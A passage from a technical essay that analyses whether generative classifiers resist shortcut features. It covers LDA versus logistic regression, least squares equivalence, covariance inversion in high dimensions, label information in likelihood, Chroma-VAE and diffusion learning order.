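In the last row, the core feature alone would misclassify fewer than one example in a million, while the shortcut alone misclassifies one in a hundred. Yet LDA gives them equal influence, and its accuracy on minority examples is 50%. So the fourth claim doesn't hold for LDA if "consistent" means agreeing with the label more often. A feature has more influence in LDA when the gap between its class means is large relative to its within-class variance, and a two-valued shortcut with few exceptions has a very small variance.

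Logistic regression does not make this mistake when data are unlimited. The exact log-odds are

$$\frac{2}{s^2}\,x_{\text{core}}+\frac{\ln 9}{B}\,x_{\text{short}},$$

which is a linear function of the features, so logistic regression can represent it and converges to it. The weight on the core feature is the same as LDA's. Li and colleagues explain LDA's robustness by saying that a generative classifier gives less weight to features that are not consistently tied to the label. That is true, but logistic regression does it too in this limit, and it does it better. With enough data, LDA is never the better of the two on minority examples in this problem. Any advantage it has must come from how the two methods behave when data are limited.

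### The experiments with limited data

In the first experiment the inputs had 1,026 dimensions and a noise variance of 0.36, with $s=0.15$. Li and colleagues trained both classifiers on between 16 and 4,096 examples and repeated each run with 25 random seeds. The logistic regression had no regularization.

The two methods had roughly the same average accuracy, but LDA was much more accurate on the minority group. Its accuracy was almost the same on majority and minority examples, while logistic regression's accuracy differed greatly between them. Logistic regression kept a substantial weight on the shortcut, relative to the core feature, until it had thousands of examples, while LDA gave the shortcut almost no weight with as few as 16. Logistic regression also put more weight on the noise than LDA did, and its good average accuracy came from relying on the shortcut.

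The behavior of logistic regression fits the max-margin account, which applies here because the core feature separates the classes at $s=0.15$.

Li and colleagues then raised $s$ to 0.6 and repeated the experiment. LDA now did consistently worse than logistic regression, both on average and on the minority group. The ranking matches the unlimited-data calculation, where LDA gets 63% of minority examples right and logistic regression 84%. The generative classifier went from clearly better to clearly worse because the core feature became noisier, while the training objectives stayed the same.

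To see how far each result extends, they fixed the training set at 32 examples in 1,024 dimensions and varied the scale of the shortcut, from 0 to 3, and the noise variance. For each combination, they recorded which classifier did better on average and which did better on the minority group. They call the maps of these results generalization phase diagrams, after the diagrams that show how a substance changes with temperature and pressure.

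| Better on average | Better on the minority group | Where it happens |
|---|---|---|
| LDA | LDA | Mostly at high noise variance |
| Logistic regression | Logistic regression | At low noise variance |
| Logistic regression | LDA | Moderate noise and a fairly strong shortcut |
| LDA | Logistic regression | Very rarely |

Their explanation is that large noise features make it easy for logistic regression to overfit. The rough count for Puli and colleagues' task supports this. Memorizing $k$ exceptions to the shortcut in that task takes a squared norm of about $4k/d$, which becomes about $4k/(d\sigma^2)$ when the noise has a variance of $\sigma^2$. With 32 examples, about three are exceptions. At a noise variance of 1, memorizing them takes a squared norm of about 0.01, far less than the roughly 1 needed to use the core feature. At a variance of 0.01, memorizing them takes about 1.2, which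 is more than the core feature needs.

In the third region, a strong shortcut gives logistic regression good average accuracy but lowers its accuracy on the minority group. LDA relies more on the shortcut and the noise as $s$ grows from one diagram to the next, consistent with the weight formula.

Li and colleagues also place real datasets in these regions. They put Waterbirds and FMoW, a set of satellite images, in the region where the generative classifier is better on both measures. They put CelebA and CivilComments in the mixed region, and Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from several hospitals, on the border between the two. But they based these placements on which classifier had performed better on each dataset. They did not measure the strength of the shortcut or the noise, and they acknowledge that these quantities are hard to map onto images or text. The diagrams therefore describe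 the results on real data but did not predict them.

### Least squares gives the same direction

Kasa and colleagues object that comparing LDA with logistic regression mixes the effect of the objective with the effect of the estimation procedure. LDA has a closed-form solution, while logistic regression improves its weights step by step and can end up with a poor boundary when there are many dimensions and few examples. They also argue that LDA has a built-in advantage when the data match its Gaussian assumptions exactly. In this case the data don't quite match, since the shortcut has only two values, and the mismatch hurts LDA. Because of these concerns, their own Gaussian experiment used neural networks and gradient-based training for both objectives.

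A more basic problem is that, when the covariance matrix is invertible, minimizing a purely discriminative loss gives LDA's direction without modeling the input. That loss is the squared error of a linear regression on the labels $+1$ and $-1$.

The proof is short. Suppose the training set has equally many examples of each class, and shift the data so that the overall mean is zero. The class means are then $u$ and $-u$ for some vector $u$. Least squares minimizes

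$$\frac1n\sum_i\big(y_i-w^\top x_i\big)^2,$$

and setting the gradient to zero gives

$$\Big(\frac1n\sum_i x_ix_i^\top\Big)w=\frac1n\sum_i y_ix_i=u.$$

The matrix on the left measures the total spread of the data. It is the sum of the within-class covariance and the spread between the class means, $\Sigma+uu^\top$. Substituting this and moving one term to the right gives

$$\Sigma w=(1-u^\top w)\,u \quad\Longrightarrow\quad w=(1-u^\top w)\,\Sigma^{-1}u .$$

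The factor in parentheses is just a number. To find it, multiply both sides by $u^\top$ and write $a=u^\top\Sigma^{-1}u$. This gives $u^\top w=a/(1+a)$, so the factor is $1/(1+a)$, which is positive. LDA's weights are $\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_+-\mu_-)=2\Sigma^{-1}u$. The two sets of weights point in exactly the same direction. $\blacksquare$

In the artificial data with $s=0.15$, $B=1$ and unlimited examples, least squares gives the core feature a weight of 0.941 and the shortcut 0.047. LDA gives them 88.9 and 4.44. The shortcut's weight is 5% of the core feature's in both cases, and the two classifiers make the same predictions.

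This is a well-known result. *High Dimensional Classification via Regularized and Unregularized Empirical Risk Minimization* (Mai and Liao, 2019) gives a similar proof, and *Cross-validation in high-dimensional spaces* (Treder, 2018) notes that the direction doesn't depend on the class sizes or the numbers used to encode the labels. The intercept does depend on them, and it matches the usual LDA intercept, halfway between the projected class means, only when the classes are the same size. In data as unbalanced as CelebA, that difference could change worst-group accuracy substantially, because the intercept affects how readily the classifier labels someone blond.

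The equivalence also shows that the important property of the loss is that it favors equal margins, like the margin-control losses of Puli and colleagues. Since $y^2=1$, the squared error equals $(1-m)^2$, where $m$ is the margin, so it is lowest at a margin of 1 and rises on either side.

What squared error does not have is the lasting training signal of the second claim. Its gradient for each weight is proportional to $(1-m)\,y\,x_j$, so all features share the factor $1-m$, much as they share $1/(1+e^m)$ under cross-entropy. Suppose the model has learned only the shortcut, with $B=1$. The best weight for the shortcut alone is 0.8, which leaves a factor of 0.2 on majority examples and 1.8 on minority examples. The average signal for the core feature is then

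$$0.9\times0.2+0.1\times1.8=0.36,$$

compared with 1 at the start. Under cross-entropy, the corresponding share is also 36%. In general, if the shortcut fails in a share $q$ of the examples, both losses leave $4q(1-q)$ of the original signal. At this stage squared error starves the core feature exactly as much as cross-entropy does, and yet it ends up in the LDA direction. LDA's low reliance on the shortcut in this problem is thus no evidence that modeling the input is what keeps a classifier from shortcuts.

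Squared error can also explain why LDA might do better than logistic regression with limited data. Mai and Liao analyzed two Gaussian classes when the number of dimensions is comparable to the number of examples. Squared error gave the lowest classification error among a broad family of smooth convex losses, even when they added a penalty on the weights and tuned its strength. With unlimited data, LDA and logistic regression performed equally well. Part of LDA's advantage may therefore come from squared error's advantage over logistic loss, not from Bayes' rule.

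That theory concerns average error and does not distinguish majority from minority examples. It also doesn't apply to the reversal at $s=0.6$, because it assumes Gaussian classes. Mai and Liao extend it to other distributions under a condition that rules out sparse data, but a shortcut made of a single binary feature is unlikely to meet it.

### When there are fewer examples than dimensions

The proof requires an invertible covariance matrix. With $n$ examples in two classes, the deviations from the class means span at most $n-2$ directions. In every other direction the estimated variance is zero, and LDA's formula would divide by zero. In 1,026 dimensions, the estimated matrix is therefore not invertible for any training set with fewer than 1,028 examples. This includes most of the training-set sizes in the first experiment and all of the phase diagrams, where the deviations of 32 examples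 span at most 30 of 1,024 dimensions.

Li and colleagues give the formula $\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_+-\mu_-)$ but do not say how they applied it when $\Sigma$ has no inverse. The choice matters enormously.

A common choice is the pseudo-inverse, which inverts the variance in directions where the data vary and ignores the rest. According to *Classification of high-dimensional data with spiked covariance matrix structure* (2021), Bickel and Levina proved in 2004 that LDA with a pseudo-inverse can be as bad as random guessing, and that naive Bayes, which ignores correlations between features, typically does better. *Fast rate of convergence in high dimensional linear discriminant analysis* (2009) proves that the standard rule fails to approach the best possible accuracy whenever the ratio of examples to dimensions stays below some constant less than one.

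Another choice is to add a small number $\lambda$ to every variance before inverting, which statisticians call a ridge. One might expect a tiny ridge and a pseudo-inverse to give nearly the same answer, but they give perpendicular ones. To see this, split the gap between the class means, $g$, into a part $g_{\text{in}}$ that lies in the directions where examples vary within their classes and a part $g_{\text{out}}$ that lies outside them. The pseudo-inverse discards $g_{\text{out}}$, so its weights lie entirely in the first set of directions. The ridge gives

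$$(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}g=(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}g_{\text{in}}+\frac{1}{\lambda}\,g_{\text{out}},$$

and as $\lambda$ shrinks, the last term grows without limit while the other stays bounded. The direction of the weights becomes that of $g_{\text{out}}$.

All training examples of a class get the same score along $g_{\text{out}}$, because their deviations from the class mean are perpendicular to it. $g_{\text{out}}$ is also the smallest-norm weight vector with which least squares fits every label perfectly. So LDA still agrees with least squares when it adds a tiny ridge to the within-class covariance, but not when it uses a pseudo-inverse of that covariance.

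#### What 16 examples can reveal

A rough calculation for 16 examples shows how each method affects the shortcut. It uses $B=1$, $s=0.15$ and a noise variance of 0.36, as in the first experiment. The 1,024 noise features contribute about 369 to each example's squared length, far more than the core feature and the shortcut do.

With the pseudo-inverse, the few directions in which the data vary are almost entirely noise, and the variances along them are roughly equal. Inverting equal variances amounts to multiplying them by a constant, so the pseudo-inverse is roughly proportional to the covariance matrix. LDA therefore multiplies the gap between the means by the variance, when it should divide by it. The core feature gets $2\times0.0225=0.045$ and the shortcut gets $1.6\times0.36=0.58$, so on average the shortcut has about 13 times the weight of the core feature. The weights also have large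 random errors.

With a tiny ridge, the weights follow $g_{\text{out}}$. Removing $g_{\text{in}}$ barely changes the entries for the core feature and the shortcut, so their weights are roughly proportional to their gaps, 2 and 1.6. The shortcut therefore gets about 0.8 times the core feature's weight.

With this method, logistic regression and LDA would be almost the same classifier. The core feature and the shortcut together can supply less than a tenth of the margin that each example needs, and the rest has to come from that example's own noise. If an example had more margin than necessary, the classifier could reduce its norm by using less of that noise. The max-margin classifier therefore gives all 16 examples the same margin, as least squares does.

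A third method divides each feature by its within-class standard deviation before using the pseudo-inverse. All features then have a variance of 1, so multiplying by the variance leaves the weights unchanged. The scaling also divides each feature's gap by its standard deviation, and converting the weights back to the original units divides by the standard deviation again. Each weight is therefore the original gap divided by the variance, which is the weight LDA would have with unlimited data.

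| Method, with 16 examples | Approximate weight of shortcut relative to core feature |
|---|---|
| Pseudo-inverse | 13 |
| Tiny ridge, or least squares with the smallest weights | 0.8 |
| Logistic regression | 0.8 |
| Rescaling each feature, then pseudo-inverse | 0.05 |
| LDA with unlimited data | 0.05 |

With a random error of about 0.1, the rescaled version would put little weight on the shortcut in most runs. Li and colleagues found that with 16 examples, LDA gave the shortcut almost no weight, while logistic regression gave it a lot. Of the three ways to invert the covariance, only rescaling fits that result.

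If they did rescale, the experiment's success would depend on the core feature having its own coordinate, and no pixel or word in real data gives it one. They chose LDA over naive Bayes because rotating the data rotates LDA's weights and leaves its predictions unchanged. Rescaling each feature separately removes that property when the covariance is singular. A random rotation would spread the core feature and the shortcut over all 1,026 coordinates, each with a variance of about 0.36. Rescaling would then do almost nothing, and LDA would behave like the plain pseudo-inverse.

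After rescaling, the size of the shortcut and the noise variance don't affect LDA's predictions. All the boundaries within a phase diagram would then come from changes in logistic regression, which fits the explanation that large noise features make it overfit.

#### Near the point where examples equal dimensions

The covariance also causes trouble just before and after it becomes invertible. *High Dimensional Binary Classification under Label Shift* (2022) proves that LDA's error peaks when there are about as many examples as dimensions, however well separated the classes are. *The Peaking Phenomenon in Semi-supervised Learning* (2016) cites Raudys and Duin's explanation that the smallest variances are hard to estimate but have a large effect once inverted. *On the Peaking Phenomenon of the Lasso in Model Selection* (2009) notes that least squares has the same peak.

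The first experiment passes through this point at about 1,026 examples. For larger training sets, *On the dimension effect of regularized linear discriminant analysis* (2017) shows that estimating the covariance when the class means are known multiplies the distance between the classes by $\sqrt{1-d/n}$. At 4,096 examples this factor is 0.87, which has no visible effect on accuracy because the core feature alone puts each class mean 6.7 standard deviations from the boundary. At 1,100 examples the factor is 0.26, and accuracy would still be about 96%. Accuracy stays this high because the core feature is very clean. At $s=0.6$, the same factor would leave LDA with a much smaller margin.

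#### Giving logistic regression the same information

Discriminative classifiers can also be trained on rescaled features. Dividing each feature by its within-class standard deviation changes the class mean of the core feature to 6.7 and that of the shortcut to 1.3. With 16 examples, the max-margin classifier weights the two features roughly in proportion to these means. Converted back to the original units, the weights have a ratio of 44 to 2.2, so the shortcut gets 0.05 times the weight of the core feature, the same as under LDA.

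A generative classifier has to estimate the within-class variance, while training with cross-entropy doesn't require it, so the generative view identifies useful information. But once logistic regression has that information, LDA has no remaining advantage in this calculation at this sample size. An experiment that gave both classifiers the same rescaled features, and then rotated the inputs, would separate the effect of the objective from the effect of the coordinates.

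## Why modeling the whole input need not teach how it depends on the label

Linear discriminant analysis always uses the label, because it stores a separate mean for every feature in every class. But a neural network receives the label as one more input, and it can model the features without using it. Whether the third of the four claims holds for networks therefore depends on how much the label improves the prediction. That improvement is tiny compared with the rest of the loss, and a shortcut can make it even smaller.

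### How much a label can improve the likelihood

Suppose one model has learned the true $p(x\mid y)$, while another has learned the true distribution of inputs, $p(x)$, but ignores the label. By Bayes' rule, the first model's average advantage in log-likelihood is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p(x\mid y)}{p(x)}\right]=\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p(y)}\right]=H(y)-H(y\mid x)\;\le\; H(y)\;\le\;\log C .$$

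Here $C$ is the number of classes, $H(y)$ is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the input, and $H(y\mid x)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Their difference is the mutual information between input and label. With ten equally common classes, it is at most $\log_2 10$, or 3.3 bits. For the blond-hair label in CelebA, the limit is 0.61 bits because most people in the dataset are not blond.

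A CIFAR-10 photograph contains far more information than its label, which carries at most 3.3 bits. Each picture measures 32 by 32 pixels with three color values per pixel, for a total of 3,072 values. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, estimated that even a perfect model of web images this size would have a loss of about 6,800 nats, or 9,800 bits, per image. The label therefore accounts for at most about 0.03% of the loss. Papers usually report this loss in bits per color value, called bits per dimension, rounded to two decimals. On that scale 3.3 bits is 0.001, so a model could ignore the label completely without visibly changing the reported figure.

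Van den Oord, Espeholt and colleagues (2016) saw this with ImageNet in *Conditional Image Generation with PixelCNN Decoders*. An ImageNet label is one of 1,000, so it carries at most 10 bits. Giving their model the label made little difference to the likelihood, but the generated pictures looked much better, and those from different classes were clearly distinct. The model had learned to use the label, although this barely affected its loss.

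Other models do ignore unnecessary inputs. In a variational autoencoder (VAE), an encoder compresses an image into a short code and a decoder reconstructs the image from it. *InfoVAE* (2017) shows that if the decoder is powerful enough to model the images alone, training can reach its optimum with a code that carries no information about the image. Unlike this code, a label comes with the data, so ignoring it always raises the lowest achievable loss by the mutual information between label and image. The best possible generative classifier therefore uses the label, but a model that ignores it may be only a few bits worse.

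### Accuracy and likelihood in early generative classifiers

In *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019) studied what this means for classification. Jacobsen had led the 2018 paper that criticized cross-entropy for giving networks no incentive to explain the whole input. The 2019 study found that the likelihood loss also has a weakness.

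Their main model was a flow, an invertible network that turns an image into a list of numbers whose probability is easy to compute. Each class had its own Gaussian over those numbers. They also trained PixelCNN++, an autoregressive model that predicts an image pixel by pixel. For both, they compared training on the likelihood alone with training that added a classification loss, $-\log p(y\mid x)$.

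| Model on CIFAR-10 | Training loss | Accuracy | Bits per dimension (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow | Likelihood | 56.8% | 3.47 |
| Flow | Likelihood and classification | 83.2% | 3.54 |
| PixelCNN++ | Likelihood | 25.5% | 3.05 |
| PixelCNN++ | Likelihood and classification | 85.8% | 3.34 |

With likelihood training alone, PixelCNN++ modeled the pictures better than the flow did but classified them much worse. Adding the classification loss raised the flow's accuracy by 26 points and worsened its likelihood by 0.07 bits per dimension, or about 215 bits per picture. The label carries at most 3.3 bits of information, so the likelihood loss by itself favors the less accurate flow. To counter this, Fetaya and colleagues divided the likelihood term by 3,072 and left the classification term unchanged.

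They also pointed out that a model that ignores the label loses at most $\log C$, while one that makes a confident mistake can lose any amount. A model that gives the correct one of ten labels a probability of 0.001 loses 10 bits on that picture, compared with 3.3 bits for a model that treats all ten labels alike. Until a model has reliably learned how the classes differ, treating them alike is safer.

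On MNIST, the flow reached 96.9% accuracy with the likelihood loss alone. Its images contain only about 970 bits by the flow's own measure, so the label can account for about 0.34% of the loss, eleven times its share in CIFAR-10. Fetaya and colleagues concluded that the problem is the large amount of variation unrelated to the class. To test this, they replaced the digits' black backgrounds with grayscale CIFAR-10 photographs, which made the images much harder to model but left the digits as easy to tell apart.

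On plain MNIST, the model gave blends of two real images a low likelihood, as it should. On CIFAR-10, blends were on average slightly *more* likely than real images, and the same happened with the digits on photographic backgrounds. But these models were trained with the added classification loss, and accuracy on the new dataset was 98%. The experiment therefore shows that unrelated variation makes a model worse at recognizing unrealistic inputs, but not how far accuracy would fall with likelihood training alone.

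Likelihood and accuracy do not always conflict. In *Score-Based Generative Classifiers*, Zimmermann, Schott and colleagues (2021) trained a type of diffusion model on CIFAR-10 to maximize likelihood, with no classification loss. It reached 95.04% accuracy at 3.11 bits per dimension, nearly matching a discriminative network's 95.42%. This may be partly because the model feeds the label into the network itself, whereas the flow uses the label only to select a Gaussian after the network has processed the image. Still, learning how the input depends on the label did not by itself make the classifier more robust. On images with corruptions other than noise, its accuracy was 75.7%, compared with 80.2% for the discriminative network.

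Some newer models may still underuse the label. *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier* gives this as one possible reason why a plain autoregressive image model classifies less well than it could. The paper fine-tunes the model to raise the likelihood of each image under its correct label and lower it under a wrong one. It also found that adding noise too faint to see changed 69% of an image's tokens and noticeably shifted its likelihood. Combining the likelihoods of several noisy copies improved accuracy.

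### What the shortcut leaves for the core feature

The label provides a few bits of information about the input in total. The core feature may not account for all of them, because a shortcut carries some of the same information.

Take two equally common labels, a core feature that always equals the label, and a shortcut that equals it 90% of the time. If the shortcut fails in a share $q$ of the examples, the uncertainty about the label that remains after seeing the shortcut is

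$$H(q) = -q\log_2 q-(1-q)\log_2(1-q).$$

For $q=0.1$ this is 0.47 bits, so the shortcut carries the other 0.53 bits. The core feature carries the full bit.

A model that treats the features as independent given the label has no way to predict the core feature from the shortcut. Without using the label it can only guess the core feature's value, which costs 1 bit per example. It gains that full bit by linking the core feature to the label, whether or not it has already linked the shortcut. (The two links together gain 1.53 bits, which is more than $\log_2 2=1$. The bound compares against a model that already knows how the features occur together, and this model can learn that only through the label.)

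A more expressive model can notice that the core feature usually agrees with the shortcut. It then predicts the core feature correctly 90% of the time without using the label, and the label can save it only the remaining 0.47 bits. The chain rule for mutual information splits the single bit accordingly, with $s$ for the shortcut and $c$ for the core feature:

$$I(y;s,c)=I(y;s)+I(y;c\mid s)=0.53+0.47 .$$

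| Shortcut agrees with label | Shortcut's information about the label | Gain from linking the core feature, independent features | Gain from linking the core feature, expressive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.53 bits | 1 bit | 0.47 bits |
| 95% | 0.71 bits | 1 bit | 0.29 bits |
| 99% | 0.92 bits | 1 bit | 0.08 bits |
| 99.9% | 0.99 bits | 1 bit | 0.01 bits |
| 100% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |

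The last column is also the cross-entropy of a classifier that uses only the shortcut. This is because $\log p(x\mid y)$ splits into $\log p(x)$ and a discriminative part, and a model that already has $p(x)$ right can improve only the discriminative part. Learning the core feature would then reduce the generative model's loss by exactly as much as the discriminative model's.

A model in this state can look perfect as a model of the inputs. Suppose it has learned

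$$\hat p(s,c\mid y)=p(s\mid y)\,p(c\mid s),$$

so that it predicts the shortcut from the label and the core feature from the shortcut. Consider a minority example whose shortcut is $+1$ and whose core feature is $-1$, which means that the correct label is $-1$. The model gives this input a probability of $0.9\times0.1=0.09$ under the label $+1$ and $0.1\times0.1=0.01$ under the label $-1$. It therefore chooses the wrong label by 9 to 1. Yet the average of the two probabilities is 0.05, exactly how often this input occurs in the data, and the other three combinations come out right as well. The model knows precisely how often every input occurs and misclassifies every minority example.

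The gradient towards the missing link shrinks too. Let the model predict the core feature from a weighted sum of the shortcut and the label:

$$p(c\mid s,y)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-c\,(as+uy)}} .$$

Since $c$ always equals $y$, the derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to the label's weight $u$ is simply the probability that the model gives to the wrong value of the core feature. At the start this is one half. After the model has learned to predict the core feature from the shortcut, with $a=\ln 9$ and $u$ still at zero, it is 0.1 on majority examples and 0.9 on minority examples. The average is

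$$0.9\times0.1+0.1\times0.9=0.18,$$

or 36% of the starting value. Cross-entropy and squared error left the same 36% once the model had learned the shortcut. Gradient starvation has come back inside the likelihood loss, with the same formula, $4q(1-q)$. The shortcut now starves the *link* between core feature and label, whereas under cross-entropy it also starves the detection of the core feature.

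That difference could still help the generative model. A discriminative network that has never learned to detect hair must learn both to detect it and to connect it to the label, while a generative model that already predicts hair well only has to learn the connection. This may not help much in practice, because adding $p(x)$ to the training of a text classifier brought no benefit on CivilComments.

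The order of learning also matters. If the model links the core feature to the label first, the shortcut adds no further information about the label, and the core feature accounts for the whole bit.

Real shortcuts vary a lot in how much of the label's information they carry. In the CelebA training data, gender carries only 0.08 of the 0.61 bits in the blond-hair label, because most women are not blond either. If hair determined the label exactly, it would still provide 0.52 bits to a model that had already learned the link with gender. By this measure, CelebA is a fairly mild test. With balanced classes, a shortcut as reliable as the Waterbirds background leaves only 0.29 of the label's 1 bit for other features to provide.

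When the shortcut and the core feature agree in every example, swapping their values leaves the dataset unchanged, so the data contains no evidence of which one will still predict the label in a new setting. Whatever the training objective, any preference between them has to come from the model, the training method or outside knowledge.

### Representing a feature without using it

Yang and colleagues tested the difference between representing a feature and using it to classify. They took the hair-color task from CelebA and added a small blue square, 10 by 10 pixels, to 90% of the training photographs of blond people and to none of the others. They trained an ordinary discriminative classifier, froze it, and then trained a decoder to reconstruct the photograph from the classifier's internal values. The decoder reproduced the blue square sharply, but the faces of blond people all came out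 looking much the same, because the classifier had kept the square and discarded most of the face.

A VAE has to encode the face to reconstruct it. Yang and colleagues trained one VAE together with a classifier that took its code as input, and trained another without labels before adding a classifier. They mostly studied hybrids like these, but also included a class-conditional model, which classifies by $p(x\mid y)$. The table gives the accuracy when the square appears on all blond people, on nobody, or on everyone *except* blond people.

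| Model | Square on blond people | No squares | Square on everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminative classifier | 99.8% | 90.9% | 4.5% |
| VAE and classifier, trained together | 99.7% | 89.5% | 4.7% |
| VAE first, classifier afterwards | 99.6% | 91.5% | 9.9% |
| Class-conditional generative model | 93.5% | 61.2% | 4.0% |
| Chroma-VAE | 95.6% | 91.8% | 87.2% |
| Classifier trained without squares | 95.6% | 94.6% | 92.1% |

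The plain VAE classifier did no better than the discriminative one when the square moved to the other class. Its classifier was still trained with cross-entropy and could use the square, which the latent code encoded along with other features.

Chroma-VAE, the method they proposed, shows that the code can also contain usable information about hair. It splits the code into two parts. The decoder receives both, but the first classifier receives only one. Because the square is predictive and easy to encode, it ends up mainly in the part that the classifier receives, and the other part has to describe the rest of the photograph. They then discard the first classifier and train a second one on the other part. With the misplaced square, the second classifier's accuracy was 87.2%, compared with 6.0% for the first. Learning to reconstruct the photograph had put information about hair into the code,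 but a classifier used it only when trained on the part that mostly left out the square.

The class-conditional model's failure bears most directly on the third claim, but it is hard to interpret. The model had the lowest accuracy of all the models on ordinary photographs without squares, so it was probably a poor model anyway. The test was also unusually hard. No training photograph of a dark-haired person had a blue square, so even a perfect model of $p(x\mid y)$ would treat the square as very strong evidence for "blond". A model that predicts pixels separately may count that evidence up to 300 times, once for each color value in the square. The fourth claim would fail here even if the third were true, because the shortcut was at least as consistent as the core feature.

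The same applies to the Colored MNIST results, where color is the more consistent feature in training. A VAE classifier scored 13.2% after the colors changed, and Chroma-VAE scored 72.4%.

Yang and colleagues also tested cases in which the shortcut always agreed with the label during training. In one, each image combined a handwritten 0 or 1 with a picture of a coat or a dress, and the clothing was the core feature. The discriminative classifier scored 0.6% on its worst group and Chroma-VAE scored 73.8%. With gender and hair color in CelebA, the figures were 29.4% and 54.4%. These results don't contradict the symmetry argument, because Chroma-VAE relies on an assumption from outside the data that the shortcut takes less information to encode than the core feature. Yang and colleagues note that this may not be true of a whole background, such as the land or water in Waterbirds.

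### Evidence that models learn the label's small share

Even if the label's effect on the input accounts for only a small share of the loss, the gradient for the parameters that model this effect need not be small. In the Gaussian model with independent features, the rest of the input does not affect the core feature's update. In a neural network, modeling the skin and wallpaper in a photograph can take up parameters and capacity that could otherwise model the hair, but this should be less of a problem with larger models and more data.

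Henighan and colleagues measured how much image models learn from captions, which reduce the loss by a similarly small amount. They compared the loss on an image given its caption with the loss given a blank one. For models with a billion parameters, captions lowered the loss on images 32 pixels wide by an average of about 8 nats, or roughly 0.1%. The models had therefore learned to use the captions even though the gain was small. The reduction grew slowly with model size, roughly as the logarithm of the number of parameters.

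They also fine-tuned their image models to classify ImageNet pictures. Larger models kept improving at this even where the generative loss had almost levelled off, and Henighan and colleagues concluded that much of an image's meaning lies in the "last few bits". This supports the idea that small improvements in likelihood can matter a lot. But the fine-tuning used labels and a classification loss, so although it shows that the features were available, as in the VAE, it doesn't show that a generative classifier would use them.

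When Li and colleagues trained a diffusion model as a generative classifier on CelebA, its loss on held-out photographs fell as its class-balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two labels) rose. On Waterbirds, accuracy fell when the model began to overfit and its held-out loss rose. If the model had been getting better only at modeling details such as skin and wallpaper, accuracy would not have followed the loss in this way.

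The CelebA model reached 90% class-balanced accuracy early in training. Given the proportions in the training data, a classifier that called every woman blond and every man not blond would reach only 71%, so the model must have learned something about hair. But it could have reached 90% without learning to recognize blond men. A classifier that labeled every woman correctly and every man "not blond" would score 97%, because only 6% of blond people in the data are men.

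The agreement between loss and accuracy also holds within single training runs, where many things improve together. It can fail between different models. For example, PixelCNN++ had a better likelihood than the flow but less than half its accuracy. Diffusion models may be less prone to this mismatch because their usual loss is not exactly the likelihood. *Revisiting Autoregressive Models for Generative Image Classification* (2026) notes that earlier work classified more accurately with equal weights for all noise levels than with the weights that give the likelihood bound. The $\log C$ limit applies to the likelihood, and a different weighting can change the label's share of the loss.

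Generated samples are a less reliable guide. At the point where Li and colleagues' model reached 90% accuracy, its pictures still had obvious flaws. They explain this with a mixture,

$$\tilde p(x\mid y)=\lambda\,p(x\mid y)+(1-\lambda)\,p_{\text{other}}(x),$$

where $p_{\text{other}}$ ignores the label. It adds the same amount to the score of every label, so if the labels are equally common, the ranking and the accuracy stay the same. With a small $\lambda$, nearly all the samples come from $p_{\text{other}}$, which can be as bad as one likes.

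Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015) had made a similar argument in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*. Mixing a good model with white noise, with 1% of the weight on the model and 99% on the noise, lowers the log-likelihood by at most $\ln 100$, or 4.6 nats. It also hardly affects classification, because the good model gives real images a vastly higher probability than the noise does.

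A model can also generate a feature correctly without using it to classify. Li and colleagues generated pictures from the same starting noise at several points in training, and the final one showed a blond man. They took this as a sign that the model had come to associate hair color less with gender, and wrote that generating a feature is "sufficient but not necessary" to show that the classifier uses it. But a model could return a stored training photograph with the requested label 99% of the time, and otherwise sample from a model that has linked only gender to the label. Nearly all of its samples would have the right hair color, including those of blond men. On a new photograph, however, the stored pictures would contribute almost nothing to the likelihood, and the model would classify by gender. A more direct test would measure how the score for "blond" changes when only the hair in a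 photograph changes.

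## Which features a generative model learns first

According to Li and colleagues, generative classifiers "must eventually model the core features as well". But generative models learn features in their own order, some much later than others, and can learn a shortcut well before the core feature.

### A linear denoiser

The order is easiest to see in a diffusion model cut down to one noise level and one weight. Let a feature $x$ have mean zero and variance $v$. Training adds noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and the denoiser multiplies the noisy value by $w$ to estimate the original. (Most diffusion models estimate the noise instead, but given the noisy input, either estimate yields the other.) With $z$ for a standard Gaussian variable, the expected squared error is

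$$\mathbb{E}\big[(w(x+\sigma z)-x)^2\big]=(1-w)^2\,v+w^2\sigma^2 .$$

The first term is the part of the feature that the denoiser loses, and the second is the noise that it lets through. The sum is lowest at $w^*=v/(v+\sigma^2)$. Gradient descent with very small steps of size $\eta$ changes the weight at the rate

$$\frac{dw}{d\tau}=-2\eta\,(v+\sigma^2)\,(w-w^*),$$

so the distance to $w^*$ shrinks as $e^{-2\eta(v+\sigma^2)\tau}$ over training time $\tau$.

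With many features, the weight becomes a matrix. The covariance of the data splits the input into perpendicular directions, called principal components, each with its own variance. Wang and Pehlevan (2025) showed in *An Analytical Theory of Spectral Bias in the Learning Dynamics* that when the data have mean zero, the equation above applies to each direction separately.

Suppose one direction has variance 100, another has variance 1, and the noise variance is 0.01. The denoiser learns the two directions at rates proportional to 100.01 and 1.01, so the weaker one takes about 99 times as long. When the denoiser has covered 95% of the distance for the strong direction, it has covered 3% for the weak one.

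The gap depends on the noise level:

| Noise variance | Final weight, strong direction | Final weight, weak direction | Time for weak relative to strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.9999 | 0.99 | 99 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 51 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 2 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 1 |

At high noise, the two directions take about equally long to learn, but learning the weak one barely improves denoising. The denoiser can recover the weak direction only at low noise, where learning it is slow.

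This is a different problem from gradient starvation, in which learning one feature shrinks the training signal for another. The strong direction does not appear in the weak direction's equation, so neither fitting the strong direction nor deleting it from the data changes how fast the denoiser learns the weak one. The weak direction's signal is small from the start but lasts until the denoiser has learned that direction, so in this model longer training fully solves the problem.

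Not every generative model learns high-variance features first. Squared error measures mistakes in raw units, so mistakes in a low-variance direction add little to the loss. The Gaussian classifier with fixed variances divides each feature's error by its within-class variance, so it learns the means of low-variance features faster.

### Deeper and convolutional networks

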